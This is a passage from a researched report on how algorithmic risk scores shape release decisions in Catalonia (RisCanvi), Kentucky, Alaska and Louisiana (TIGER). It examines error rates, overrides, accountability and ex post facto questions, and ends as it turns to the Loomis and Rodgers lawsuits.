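The value of overrides depends partly on how many risk levels need correcting. An official study from 2014 gave RisCanvi a sensitivity of 77%, meaning that 77% of those who reoffended had been rated medium or high, and a specificity of 57%. Both press articles misread the first figure as the share of people rated medium or high who went on to reoffend. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 released prisoners reoffend. The tool would flag 85 of them, but also 383 of the 890 who don't, so about 82% of its warnings would be wrong. AlgorithmWatch reports the same figure from an outside researcher.

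The department has since revised the tool and its cut-offs. Singh and Castillo found the opposite problem in the version they tested. They used the Catalan justice department's records of thousands of releases to check whether each person returned to prison for a new crime within five years. Among 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% did. RisCanvi missed 84% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Its accuracy was 71.5%, hardly better than predicting that nobody would return. If staff changed only a few percent of the risk levels, they left most of these misses uncorrected, though they could still have opposed early release for other reasons.

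Singh and Castillo then built simple points-based tools from newer data, designed so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a score. RisCanvi's formula doesn't guarantee this. They found 78 versions of similar accuracy that weighted the items quite differently. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of prisoners, but they disagreed about the rest. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest of the 78 scores, on the principle that doubt should favour the person who stands to lose their liberty. On the 2019 releases, this method would have missed 31% of those who returned to prison and wrongly flagged 28% of those who didn't. Whether that is better than RisCanvi depends on how much weight each kind of error gets, and the method has been tested only on past records.

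In January 2024 the department published an external audit by the company Dribia, *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (Departament de Justícia, Drets i Memòria, 2024). According to Singh and Castillo, it documented the high rate of missed reoffenders and different false alarm rates for Spaniards and foreigners. It also recommended replacing the formula with boosted decision trees, but in Singh and Castillo's tests the simple points tools predicted about as well.

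For *Automating (In)Justice*, the auditing company Eticas tried to reconstruct from outside how RisCanvi behaves and, with the human-rights group Irídia, examined its effects. Desmarais (2024) reports for Euronews that Eticas interviewed inmates and found "substantial deficiencies" in the tool's reliability. Interviews can show how prisoners experience RisCanvi, but Singh and Castillo's records are better evidence of its error rate. Eticas's director, Gemma Galdón, told Pascual in 2021 that without clear instructions on when to follow the risk level, some staff would simply approve whatever the software produced.

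*El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of Spanish public-sector algorithms, argues that human oversight is ineffective in practice. Alemán Aróstegui's interviews support the narrower claim that some staff deferred to RisCanvi while others ignored it or worked around it. The official override rate does not show how many staff were in each group.

### What the judge sees

The judge has final authority over parole but knows less about the score than the people who produced it. The justice department's office can open the notes and ratings and see whether anyone changed the level. The judge usually gets the levels without an explanation, sometimes as a string of letters such as "M-M-A-B-A", the Spanish initials for medium, medium, high, low and high. None of the three judges Alemán Aróstegui interviewed had received official information about how RisCanvi works. All three said the level was important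 but did not determine their decisions. Several prison staff, however, said judges sometimes used a high level to refuse leave and disregarded the rest of the report.

Each person involved can hold someone else responsible. The psychologist wrote a note but did not rate the item. The validator rated it but may never have met the prisoner, and the designers chose the weights without seeing the validator or the prisoner. The judge can cite the prison's report. AlgorithmWatch says that a prisoner would find it very hard to appeal against the risk level itself, because judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker. To contest a refusal, a prisoner may need to find out which note, rating or weight produced the "high" level, and this is unlikely to be in the judge's order.

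The original level may remain in the case even after staff override it. Singh and Castillo cite a 2026 investigation by the newspaper Público, which reported that prison teams had lowered high levels and given reasons, but prosecutors still quoted the original levels in parole proceedings as grounds for refusing release. Only one of the three judges Alemán Aróstegui interviewed knew that staff were allowed to change a level.

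## Kentucky and Alaska: release required by a score

Kentucky's 2011 law let judges refuse the releases it recommended, just as a Catalan judge can refuse parole to a prisoner with a low risk level. In January 2017 Kentucky's Supreme Court removed that choice for many minor charges. If a defendant's risk score is low enough, court staff release him on recognizance before a judge sees the case. Alaska adopted a related rule in January 2018, though release still required a judge's order. Alaska's legislature returned discretion to judges in two steps, in 2018 and 2019.

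### Release without a judge

From November 2015, each Kentucky judge could choose whether to let staff release certain defendants, and from January 1, 2017, judges had to allow it, according to *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide* (Christopher, Rowe and Sturtevant, 2024). The court first called this administrative release, and since January 2024 has called it the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol. An arraignment is the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge.

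Two employees handle each case. According to Darcy's *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*, a pretrial specialist enters the details of the police citation and interviews the defendant if he agrees. A risk assessment specialist then scores him on the PSA, the points tool that Kentucky has used since 2013. The pretrial specialist compares the charge and the score with the court's criteria. A defendant who meets all of them is released. If he fails any, the pretrial specialist must call a judge within 24 hours of booking and send the citation, the criminal history, the risk scores and a recommendation.

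The specialist therefore applies a decision that the Supreme Court made in advance. She can't hold an eligible defendant or release an ineligible one based on her own view of how dangerous he is. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page describes the protocol as allowing release "without being presented to a judge". The protocol covers people at low or moderate risk whose charge is a nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanor or one of certain Class D felonies.

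Many exclusions narrow this group. *Pretrial Release Outcomes 1/1/2024* (Sturtevant, Garrison and Collins, 2025) lists contempt, probation violations, bail jumping, breaches of protective orders, and offences that the court regards as public safety concerns. People who have missed court or broken the conditions of an earlier release are also ineligible. In the 13 months to January 2025, 26,250 of 132,709 periods of pretrial custody, about one in five, ended in this kind of release.

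Kentucky's rule requires release when a defendant's PSA score is below the cut-off, but it never requires detention. Above the cut-off, a judge decides and may still release the defendant. The judge receives the score and a recommendation but may ignore both.

### A defendant on each side of the cut-off

According to the law firm Adams Attorneys, a 2016 order let local courts extend automatic release to defendants with a risk score of 8 or 9, the top of the moderate range. The standard schedule therefore stopped at 7, and a single point could decide whether a defendant qualified. Neither of the PSA's main scores goes above 6, so the order presumably added the two together.

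Police arrest two hypothetical men, aged 23 and 22, for the same shoplifting offence. Each has one earlier misdemeanor conviction, served a month in jail for it, and missed one court date in that case last year. The table applies the PSA's published point values to both men.

| | Aged 23 | Aged 22 |
|---|---|---|
| **New arrest:** misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier jail sentence | 2 | 2 |
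| Missed court date in the past two years | 1 | 1 |
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 |
| Points, converted to a score from 1 to 6 | 4 points, score 3 | 6 points, score 4 |
| **Missed court:** earlier conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 2 |
| Points, converted to a score from 1 to 6 | 3 points, score 4 | 3 points, score 4 |
| **Combined score** | **7** | **8** |

Staff would have released the older man. The younger man would have waited for a judge, who might have released him an hour later or set bail he couldn't pay. In a county that had chosen to include scores of 8 and 9, staff would have released both men.

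The charge and the exclusions matter as much as the score. Under the 2016 order, a judge would have had to decide whether to release both men if the charge had been a second drunk-driving offence. Under the criteria that Sturtevant and colleagues describe, a judge would now have to decide both cases because of the missed court date alone.

### The wider rule of April 2020

When Covid-19 reached Kentucky's jails, the Supreme Court of Kentucky expanded the program to include nonviolent, nonsexual Class D felonies. The change, made in its *Kentucky Court of Justice Emergency Release Schedule for Pretrial Defendants* (2020), took effect on April 14. Local courts could already include such felonies, but none did, according to *New Data Helps Pave the Way for Bail Reform in Kentucky* (Spalding, 2021), an analysis for an advocacy group.

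The emergency order disqualified defendants whose PSA scores showed a high risk of new crime. Those with only a high risk of missing court still qualified, but they had to report to the pretrial service by phone. The justices evidently thought a missed hearing was a smaller harm than a crowded jail during an epidemic.

Some of the order's provisions were unrelated to risk. Police could no longer jail people over unpaid fines, and jails couldn't hold people just because they couldn't pay the $25 bond filing fee. A drunk defendant could leave with a willing adult or once he could look after himself, and after eight hours at the latest.

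An appendix listed the misdemeanors and Class D felonies that still required a judge. Most involved violence, sex, weapons or repeated drunk driving, but the list also included bigamy and promoting prostitution. Because it included menacing but not disorderly conduct, a police officer who broke up a shouting match could affect whether a judge saw the case by choosing between the two charges, even if the defendant's PSA score was the same.

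The starting date also meant that similar people were treated differently. On April 21 the ACLU of Kentucky (2020) asked the court to extend the order to people already in jail, some of whom would have qualified if they had been charged after April 14. The court amended the order two days later, but the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Supreme Court amends emergency release schedule* (2020) made clear that it applied only to new arrests, so a judge still decided whether to release someone arrested on April 13.

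### Releases and rearrests in 2020

Spalding compares court data for April 15 to November 30 in 2019 and 2020. The last row of the table adds the two groups together.

| | Releases, 2019 | Rearrested | Releases, 2020 | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative release | 15,281 | 8% | 31,336 | 11% |
| Release by a judge | 82,633 | 8% | 50,738 | 10% |
| Both | 97,914 | 8% | 82,074 | about 10% |

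Administrative releases doubled, while judges' releases fell by about 32,000. Arrests were down, and judges would have released many of the newly eligible defendants themselves, some after a day in custody and some on payment of bail. The totals don't show how many, so they don't establish that the order freed 16,000 people who would otherwise have stayed in jail.

Rearrests after administrative release rose by three for every 100 people, so the figures don't quite support Spalding's conclusion that releasing more people "does not compromise public safety". But they don't show that the rule caused the rise, because rearrests also increased among people whom judges released.

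Moving people from the group released by judges to the group released by staff could explain part of this pattern. Suppose that staff release 20 people with an average rearrest risk of 5%, while judges release 20 with a risk of 9% and 60 with a risk of 12%. If the rule then expands so that staff release the 20 people at 9%, the average risk for staff releases rises from 5% to 7%. The average for judges' releases also rises, from about 11% to 12%, even though nobody's risk has changed.

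That can't account for the rise in the combined rate, which would have stayed the same in this example. Either the mix of people on release had changed, or similar people were getting arrested more often. Police were making fewer arrests during the pandemic, perhaps because they let minor offences go, and the people they did arrest may have been riskier. The expanded rule may also have freed some riskier defendants whom judges would have kept in jail. Comparing two such different years can't separate these explanations. It also leaves out missed court dates, which the order treated most leniently.

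### How the court narrowed the rule again

Within months, the court began excluding some groups from required release. According to Spalding, later amendments scaled back release for people who had missed court dates, people rearrested after an earlier administrative release, and people in cases of unpaid child support or restitution. The number of people in jail awaiting trial rose from about 4,490 in early May 2020 to 7,148 in mid-December, though a recovery in arrests may explain some of the increase.

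A larger cut came on August 11, 2021, in an order that took effect the same day. *Supreme Court releases order amending emergency release schedule* (Minton, 2021), a message from the chief justice to judges and clerks, announced that defendants at high risk of missing court were no longer eligible, nor were those at moderate risk charged with a Class D drug felony. A moderate-risk defendant arrested for drug possession, who could have gone home without seeing a judge a day earlier, now had to wait for a judge's decision. The order also gave staff 24 hours, up from 12, to get such cases to a judge.

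Because a rule required release, the Supreme Court could respond to releases that went badly only by changing the rule for a whole category of defendants, including the many who would have caused no trouble. A judge who regrets a release can instead be stricter with the next similar defendant.

The current protocol replaced these emergency rules in January 2024. The court amended it in late 2024 and again in 2025, and the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Administrative Orders* list showed no further changes as of May 2026. In September 2026, the Court of Justice still described pre-arraignment release as a current service.

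### Alaska's grid

Alaska's legislature set its rule in Senate Bill 91, a 2016 criminal justice law whose bail provisions took effect in January 2018. Corrections staff used a new points tool to rate each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The law combined this rating with the type of charge in a grid. For some combinations, such as low risk and a nonviolent misdemeanor, the judge had to order release without money bail. For others, the law presumed release, but the judge could depart from that presumption by making findings about danger or risk of flight.

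Judges had to follow the grid only for the combinations that required release. For the others, they had a strong recommendation, much as in Hawaii's parole law.

The complaint that the law left judges no choice fits Alaska better than Kentucky, where judges never see the defendants whom staff release. An Alaska judge could hear a prosecutor's objection, agree with it and still have to order the release. The public would then see a judge freeing someone, although the legislature had made that decision two years earlier.

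Critics had a good example in Alaska's tool, which did not count criminal records from other states. A man with several convictions in Washington state and none in Alaska could score as low risk. If his charge was one that required release, a judge who had his Washington record couldn't use it to hold him. Kentucky's staff, by contrast, check every defendant against the national crime database, according to Darcy.

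House Bill 312, of June 2018, let judges consider out-of-state records and gave them more room to depart from the grid. The original rule had lasted about six months. House Bill 49 ended the required releases in 2019. Even good figures on missed hearings from those first six months would be little help in judging the original rule, because Alaska had introduced it at the same time as the tool and a new pretrial supervision service.

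Alaska's legislature responded to the gap in the data by restoring judges' discretion in general, including over defendants whose records were complete. It could have kept the rule and either added out-of-state convictions to the score or excluded newcomers from automatic release until staff had checked their records.

### Tied hands and jail for want of money

Supporters of rule-bound release in both states argued that money bail favours people who can pay. Two people with the same charge and record can get the same $500 bail, and only the one who has $500 goes home. A rule that requires release without payment ends this for everyone it covers, while a recommendation does so only if judges follow it, and Kentucky's judges often departed from theirs after 2011.

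Automatic release is also fast. Staff can release an eligible defendant as soon as they have scored him, before he loses his job or, as Spalding adds, his housing. Darcy also argues that automatic release saves effort for the higher-risk defendants who need supervision.

The rule does not protect anyone outside it from money bail. The hypothetical 22-year-old with a score of 8 might still have stayed in jail for lack of $500, while an almost identical man was released. The court's cut-off therefore determines who is protected from being jailed for poverty, and the court has moved it several times.

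Opponents of such rules make a serious point that a score can miss relevant information. Suppose that one of the two shoplifters told the arresting officer he would come back and hurt the shop assistant. If the officer wrote this in the citation but charged him only with theft, the threat would change neither his score nor his eligibility. A judge reading the citation might notice it. The 2020 order did bar every released defendant from contact with the alleged victim, whether or not anyone had noticed a threat.

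How much harm this does depends on how well judges use such details, and the New York and mid-Atlantic studies suggest that many use them badly. Judges will sometimes spot a real threat, but they will also jail people over impressions that have nothing to do with risk. For a shoplifting charge, with violence, weapons and protective orders already excluded, the rule probably does less harm than the discretion it replaces. The case for the rule is weaker when the charges are more serious or when, as in Alaska, the score omits something any judge would want to know.

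WTVQ's local television report *New supreme court order means ‘get out of jail free’ card* made Kentucky's 2020 order sound like a pardon, but defendants still faced their charges and had to return to court. Police told the station that the order would change little for officers.

### Who decided

When staff release a defendant under the protocol, any other specialist who applied it correctly would do the same. A higher score could change the outcome, because it would put the case before a judge. The justices of the Supreme Court, not the PSA, decided whether a moderate-risk shoplifter should be in jail, because they chose the eligible charges and the cut-off.

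The legal authority also came from the courts. In *Emptier Jails and Quicker Release*, published by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the PSA, a Kentucky pretrial official named Blair calls the arrangement "delegated release authority", meaning that the staff act for the court. Every sitting justice agreed to the 2020 order, so it was other judges who limited the trial judges' discretion.

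Blame is harder to assign when a score requires release. If a released defendant attacks someone, the trial judge can truthfully say that she was not consulted. A specialist who read the charge correctly can say that he had to release an eligible person, and a risk assessor who entered the right record can say that she had no choice about the score. The justices have to answer to voters for the rule, but none of them considered this defendant. They can defend the release only by defending the whole category, for instance by noting that about nine in ten people on administrative release in 2020 were not rearrested. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, but a victim may want to know why this particular defendant was released.

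The consequences of an error in the record also depend on whom it favours. If an assessor records a conviction the defendant doesn't have and this puts his score over the cutoff, a judge reviews the case within a day and the defence lawyer can later dispute the record. If the assessor misses a conviction and the score stays under the cutoff, the defendant goes free without a judge checking the file first. Auditing the assessors' work would therefore do more to prevent mistaken releases than questioning the trial judges, who had no part in them.

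## Louisiana since 2024: a score that closes the parole hearing

Since August 2024, Louisiana prisoners whom the state's risk tool rates moderate or high can't get parole or a hearing before the parole board. Prisoners rated low get only a hearing, where the board's members decide, and they refuse most applicants. Louisiana's rule is the reverse of Kentucky's, which can release a defendant before a judge sees the case but never keeps anyone in jail.

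### A tool for deciding who needs help

The tool is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. It grew out of a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. Ed Shihadeh, a sociologist at Louisiana State University (LSU), and Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who teaches there, developed it with the state corrections department, using a $1.75 million federal grant. ProPublica investigated the tool in April 2025 with the local outlet Verite News. Nordyke told the reporters that prisons were supposed to "flood" the people at highest risk with addiction counselling, therapy and job training.

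TIGER replaced a 13-question form called LARNA. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) reports that the old form was right 62% of the time and TIGER is right at least 80% of the time, based on 15 years of records covering more than 100,000 released prisoners. These are the makers' own figures. They are also hard to interpret because about 42% of people leaving Louisiana's prisons returned within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would be right 58% of the time. An overall accuracy rate also doesn't show how often a "moderate" rating is wrong.

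In 2021 the developers were working on separate versions for men and women, using logistic regression, the same kind of formula that Catalonia's RisCanvi uses. They split the records into ten parts and tested each version ten times, each time fitting it to nine parts and checking it on the one left out.

TIGER rates each prisoner as low, moderate or high risk. According to ProPublica, the score's inputs include the prisoner's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. A prisoner's efforts to reform while in prison do not affect the score.

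The parole board began using the scores in 2018, as one piece of evidence among several. Some members refused parole to anyone rated moderate or high risk. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the board until 2024, told ProPublica that he cared more about a prisoner's disciplinary record and completed courses. A low score could also help a prisoner's case, and law students at a clinic Nordyke co-founded used low scores to argue for their clients' release.

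### What the 2024 law requires

The parole board, formally the Committee on Parole, has seven voting members, all appointed by the governor, and usually sits in panels of three. Under the current statute, the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, a panel can grant parole only by a unanimous vote and only if the prisoner

- has committed no major disciplinary offence in the 36 months before the parole eligibility date;
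- has completed 100 hours of pre-release programming, if the prison offers it;
- has completed substance abuse treatment, where applicable;
- has completed a literacy, basic education or job skills programme, or has a high school equivalency certificate; and
- has a low-risk designation from a validated risk assessment tool that the corrections secretary has approved.

The statute doesn't name TIGER or set a maximum score for "low risk." The legislature limited parole to low-risk prisoners, but the corrections department has a lot of control over who counts as low risk. Shihadeh says LARNA put the vast majority of prisoners in the middle of the risk range. Under LARNA, the same law would have closed parole to most prisoners, whereas TIGER rates about half the prison population low risk.

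The low-risk designation was in the statute before 2024, but it had a different effect. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) sets out the old wording alongside the new. The table shows how many votes a prisoner needed on a three-member panel.

| Prisoner | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, and meets the other conditions | Two votes | Three votes |
| Moderate or high risk | Three votes | Parole barred |

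Before the change, a prisoner with a low rating needed one fewer vote. The other conditions were also different. For example, the prisoner needed only 12 months without a major disciplinary offence. The old law required a unanimous vote as a general rule, with an exception for prisoners who met the conditions. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), however, says the law once required unanimity only in limited categories of cases.

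Governor Jeff Landry signed the bill on March 5, 2024. The bill's official history, the Louisiana Legislature's *SB5* (2024), gives April 29 as the effective date. But the legislature's summary, *Résumé Digest, Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), gives August 1, which is also when the parole board's count of cancelled hearings starts.

A separate law from the same session, HB 9, abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after August 1, 2024. The risk rule therefore applies to people whose crimes came earlier, a group that will shrink over time. *An Act of Regression* (Sanders, 2024) counts Louisiana as the 17th state to end discretionary parole since 1976.

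### Alonzo Allen and Calvin Alexander

In 2012 Alonzo Allen received a 40-year sentence for several drug offences and carrying a gun. His parole had been revoked twice, and in prison he got write-ups for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. TIGER rated him a moderate risk. At his hearing in 2021 his warden told the board that Allen had worked hard to overcome his addictions and had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. One member, Alvin Roche' Jr., asked Allen whether TIGER might be wrong, and Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to parole him. When ProPublica interviewed him nearly four years later, he was sober, drove a truck full-time and had not violated his parole.

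Calvin Alexander, who is 70 and nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. The parole board was due to hear his case in September 2024, and his daughter had prepared a room for him. Two months before the hearing, prison officials told him in a letter that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and decades earlier, while on parole for a 1994 drug conviction, he had been drinking and staying out after curfew.

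ProPublica reports that Allen and Alexander had the same TIGER score and similar criminal histories. In 2021 the score was an argument against Allen that his warden could answer and the board could reject. By 2024 no argument could overcome the same score. Alexander would have kept his hearing if his rating had been low, but replacing every member of the board would have made no difference. When Louisiana refuses parole because of the score, the decision is rule-bound.

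Even with a hearing, Alexander might not have been released. He would have faced a stricter board than Allen did, and a single vote against him would have kept him in prison. Nor does Allen's success show that his score was wrong. If 40 of every 100 people rated moderate risk reoffend, the rate ProPublica uses as an illustration, the other 60, like Allen, will not. The old board could at least try to judge which group a prisoner belonged to.

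### The difference between barring a hearing and refusing parole

Hearings are cancelled because of how officials apply the statute, which restricts when a panel may grant parole but doesn't mention cancelling hearings. According to the board's annual report, prisoners must meet the corrections department's eligibility requirements, including a risk threshold, before anyone schedules a hearing.

The board's written policies are less clear. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *Parole Decisions* (2024), dated seven weeks after the rule took effect, lists the risk tool last among eight factors to consider and leaves the decision to the panel. But if only low-risk prisoners reach the panel, the risk tool can hardly count against anyone. A second policy of the same date, *Parole Eligibility and Types of Parole* (2024), disclaims any authority over eligibility, which it leaves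 to the department.

Being barred from parole differs from being refused it in ways that matter to the prisoner, even though a hearing would be a formality if the board had no power to grant parole. Alexander, who was barred, got a letter instead of a hearing. When a panel refuses parole, its members vote, and the prisoner can find out who voted no. He can also answer objections, and a member can question the score, as Roche' did.

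People refused parole at a hearing can get another one after a set wait. Under the 2024 law, the wait is five years for most people convicted of violent or sexual offences and three for some first offenders. People barred by their risk score can't get a hearing until their rating changes. Alexander, who can't read or write, answered reporters' questions by dictating to a fellow prisoner. He said officials had told him that he could do nothing to change his score, and compared it to "walking into a brick wall".

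Whether a panel can catch a mistake in the record also depends on whether the mistake lowers or raises the prisoner's score. If the department's records omit a conviction and he comes out as low risk, a panel will still examine his file before deciding on parole. If they include a parole revocation that never happened and he comes out as moderate risk, no panel will look at the file. Kentucky's release rule has the opposite weakness, because no judge checks for errors that favour the defendant.

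The legislators who made a moderate rating a bar to parole bear most of the responsibility for the result, but none of them considered Alexander's case. The board did not deny him parole, and the department applied the law. Nordyke can say that nobody built TIGER to decide who is eligible for parole. The department declined to be interviewed, and board policy forbids members from talking to the press.

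Many of the people the rule bars from parole will still leave prison early. Louisiana releases some prisoners automatically, without a board vote, on a date set by their good-time credits. In fiscal year 2025 the board began reviewing people whose risk score made them ineligible for parole but who had a good-time release coming up, to decide whether they needed extra conditions of supervision. For this group, the score postpones release and keeps the state from choosing who leaves first among the people it worries about most.

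### A low rating and then a unanimous vote

In 2025, the first full year under the rule, the board decided 391 cases. It paroled 114 people and refused 277, or 71%. The board says all 391 people had met the risk threshold, so no score required any of the refusals.

Tyrone Charles was one of the people refused. He was 20 when police arrested him for armed robbery, and in 1995 he received a 50-year sentence as a repeat offender. In July 2025, aged 53, he apologized to his victim before a three-member panel, and the head of a non-profit offered him housing and a job. ProPublica reported in a second investigation in January 2026 that two members voted to release him. The third, Steve Prator, who had been the police chief when his detectives investigated the robbery, voted no. If Charles met the conditions for a hearing, as he presumably did, two votes would have been enough under the old wording.

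A month later four of five members voted to parole Ray Soileau, who was serving 14 years for punching his mother and fighting the police who came to arrest him. His mother, who had lost a leg and needed his help, asked for his release, and the assistant police chief supported it. Carolyn Stapleton, who had spent two decades working with crime victims, considered him a danger to his family, and her vote blocked his parole. He would have needed a unanimous vote before 2024 too, because his crime involved a police officer, but he would have waited two years for another hearing instead of five.

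Press accounts of the rule are only partly accurate. On social media, ProPublica (2025) wrote that "an algorithm is now deciding if they have a shot at early release". That is close to the truth for people rated moderate or high, although legislators chose the consequence of those ratings. It is wrong for people rated low, who can lose their chance through a single write-up or an unfinished course. The April 2025 investigation called the score the sole measure of parole eligibility, but the statute lists four other conditions. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) described the board's power as largely ceded to an algorithm. The board can no longer release people above the cut-off, but it can still refuse everyone else, and each member now has a veto.

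### Why releases fell by 78%

The corrections department told reporters that TIGER rated about 13,000 people, nearly half the prison population, as moderate or high risk, though some of them would have been ineligible for parole anyway. Between August 1 and December 13, 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores. ProPublica's second investigation compares Landry's first two years in office with the two years before.

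| | Two years before January 2024 | Two years from January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings ending in parole | 48% | 26% |

The number of people paroled fell by 673, or 78%, because the board held fewer hearings and granted parole less often. If it had held only 714 hearings (its own totals for 2024 and 2025 add up to 734) but still granted parole in 48% of them, it would have released about 343 people, so fewer hearings would explain 515 of the 673. If it had held all 1,785 hearings at the new grant rate, it would have released about 462, leaving 277 to be explained by fewer hearings. The drop in hearings accounts for between 41% and 77% of the fall, depending on which change comes first in the calculation.

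The risk rule keeps the riskiest applicants from getting a hearing, so if anything it should have raised the share of hearings that end in parole. That share nearly halved instead, which means something else must have made panels stricter.

The timing also suggests that the score was not the main cause of the fall in paroles. The board paroled an average of 32 people a month in 2023, but only 71 people in all of 2024. Even if all 71 were paroled before August, when officials began cancelling hearings over risk scores, that would be only about ten a month. Most of the fall therefore happened before the rule took effect, unless officials were already applying it in the spring. In 2025, with the rule in force all year, the board decided 14% more cases than in 2024 (391, up from 343) and paroled 61% more people (114, up from 71).

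New board members probably explain much of the early decline. Landry has appointed five of the seven. Two of them, Prator and Stapleton, voted for parole in about 21% of their cases, while Sheryl Ranatza, the chairman and an appointee of the previous governor, did so nearly twice as often. New members must also complete a training course within 90 days, which may have delayed some hearings.

The unanimity requirement can have a large effect by itself. If each member of a three-member panel had a 60% chance of voting for a low-risk applicant, independently of the others, the applicant would get at least two votes 65% of the time but all three only 22% of the time. Members hear the same evidence and often agree, so the real effect is smaller. The longer period required without a disciplinary offence also keeps some low-risk people from getting a hearing.

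Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, also points to changes in the prison population. A 2017 law made more nonviolent offenders eligible for parole, which raised the number of hearings until most of that group had left. The share of prisoners convicted of violent offences grew from about 43% in 2012 to more than 55% in 2025, so the board now hears harder cases. This explains some of the long decline, but not why monthly releases fell by more than two-thirds between 2023 and 2024, since the prison population didn't change that quickly.

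The 70 cancelled hearings are the most direct evidence of the score's effect. At the old grant rate they would have led to about 34 releases, and at the 2024 rate to about 15. Both figures are probably too high, since moderate-risk applicants would have been granted parole less often than average. But the count leaves out people for whom officials never scheduled a hearing, and that group must have grown as the rule became routine. The score has certainly kept some people in prison, but the published figures don't show how many.

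### Saving the board's time

McMath, who sponsored the bill, told a Senate committee in February 2024 that hopeless petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. He wanted to "make the system run more efficiently and effectively". ProPublica objects that the number of cases the board heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023. That decline doesn't by itself refute McMath, because a board with a growing backlog might also hear fewer cases, and settling the matter would require knowing the length of the queue.

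A more basic problem with McMath's argument is that the board could have heard low-risk prisoners first without barring the others. His act requires the board, where feasible, to schedule later hearings in the order in which prisoners apply, which does not give priority to the most deserving.

The board defends the law on grounds of public safety and democratic choice. In its report, it describes the changes as the will of Louisiana's citizens and says that the fall in parole "cannot be attributed solely" to the 2024 laws, a claim the figures support. It also notes that about 23% of the people it paroled returned to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that share of everyone released. Critics use much the same figures to argue for more parole. These return rates are weak evidence for either side, because the board chose the people it thought safest, and they might have done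 well without supervision. The rates do undercut Landry's claim that those released come back "again and again", at least for people on parole.

### Inputs a prisoner can't change

Critics of the rule most often object that prisoners cannot change their age at first arrest or an old revocation. The other four conditions reward good behaviour and study, but a prisoner who meets all four is still barred from parole unless he is rated low-risk. A moderate-risk prisoner may still earn good-time credits, but he has lost the incentive that parole gave him.

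Some experts also told ProPublica that a tool can predict how many of 100 people will reoffend but not which ones, which is true of any prediction, including a board member's. The more important problem is that the rule prevents board members from considering new evidence, such as a warden's testimony. Keith Jones, who served on the board from 2018 to 2020, asked why the state should have a parole board at all if a score can take away its authority. He and two other former members did not object to using TIGER as one factor among many.

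Megan Stevenson, the economist who studied Kentucky's 2011 law, argues that the score's inputs will disadvantage Black prisoners. Black and white people use illegal drugs at similar rates, but police arrest Black people more often, so they have more drug convictions for the score to count. Scoring work history also penalizes people from places with few jobs. Black people make up nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners, more than double their share of the state's population.

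These are good reasons to expect a disparity, but measuring it would require TIGER levels broken down by race, along with the reoffending rates at each level. Even a tool that predicted equally well for both groups could bar a larger share of Black prisoners, and the 2024 law gives the board no way to correct for that in individual cases.

### Changing the terms after the sentence

The US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the risk rule appears to do this, since people have traditionally regarded the chance of parole as part of a sentence. Alexander had that chance when he went to prison, and lost it because of a rating that officials say he can't improve.

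The federal appeals court that covers Louisiana has decided similar questions both ways. Richard Delaney Kyles received a life sentence in Texas in 1975, when parole required a simple majority vote of a panel (Clarke, *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation*). A later law required two-thirds of the entire board, and the court held that applying it to him might be unconstitutional. But in Howard v. Clark (2013), the same court upheld changes to Louisiana's rules for commuting, or shortening, sentences. According to Prison Legal News' *Fifth Circuit Holds Louisiana Commutation Changes Not Ex Post Facto*, the court found the harm too speculative because even a successful applicant would only have become eligible for parole.

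A moderate-risk prisoner seems to have a better case than Howard did, since the rule blocks parole itself. The state could reply that parole was never guaranteed and that the board might have refused him anyway. Allen's release is some evidence against that reply, but the number of moderate-risk prisoners the board paroled between 2018 and 2023 would be much stronger evidence. If the board regularly paroled them, the new law took away a real chance of release.

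State law gives prisoners almost no way to challenge an ordinary denial of parole. The statute, quoted in a Louisiana opinion on FindLaw, limits court review largely to people whose parole the board revoked without a proper hearing. A prisoner barred by his score could instead challenge the law itself, which would not require a judge to review the board's opinion of him. No court appears to have ruled on the low-risk condition yet.

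The legislature has kept the low-risk rating as a condition of parole eligibility. Its most recent amendment to the parole statutes, summarized in the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026), took effect on August 1, 2026. It makes minor changes to the rules for people who committed their crimes as juveniles, who must also obtain a low-risk rating.

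## Loomis and Rodgers: two lawsuits over who is answerable for a score

Courts have not yet ruled on Louisiana's low-risk condition, but they have decided two disputes over risk scores in which a judge made the final decision. Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge should not have sentenced him with the help of a formula he couldn't inspect. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind the PSA after a man on pretrial release in New Jersey allegedly killed her son. Both lost, partly because the judges could disregard the scores.

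### The score in Loomis's file

Prosecutors in La Crosse County said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement allowed the judge, Scott Horne, to take the dropped charges into account at sentencing.

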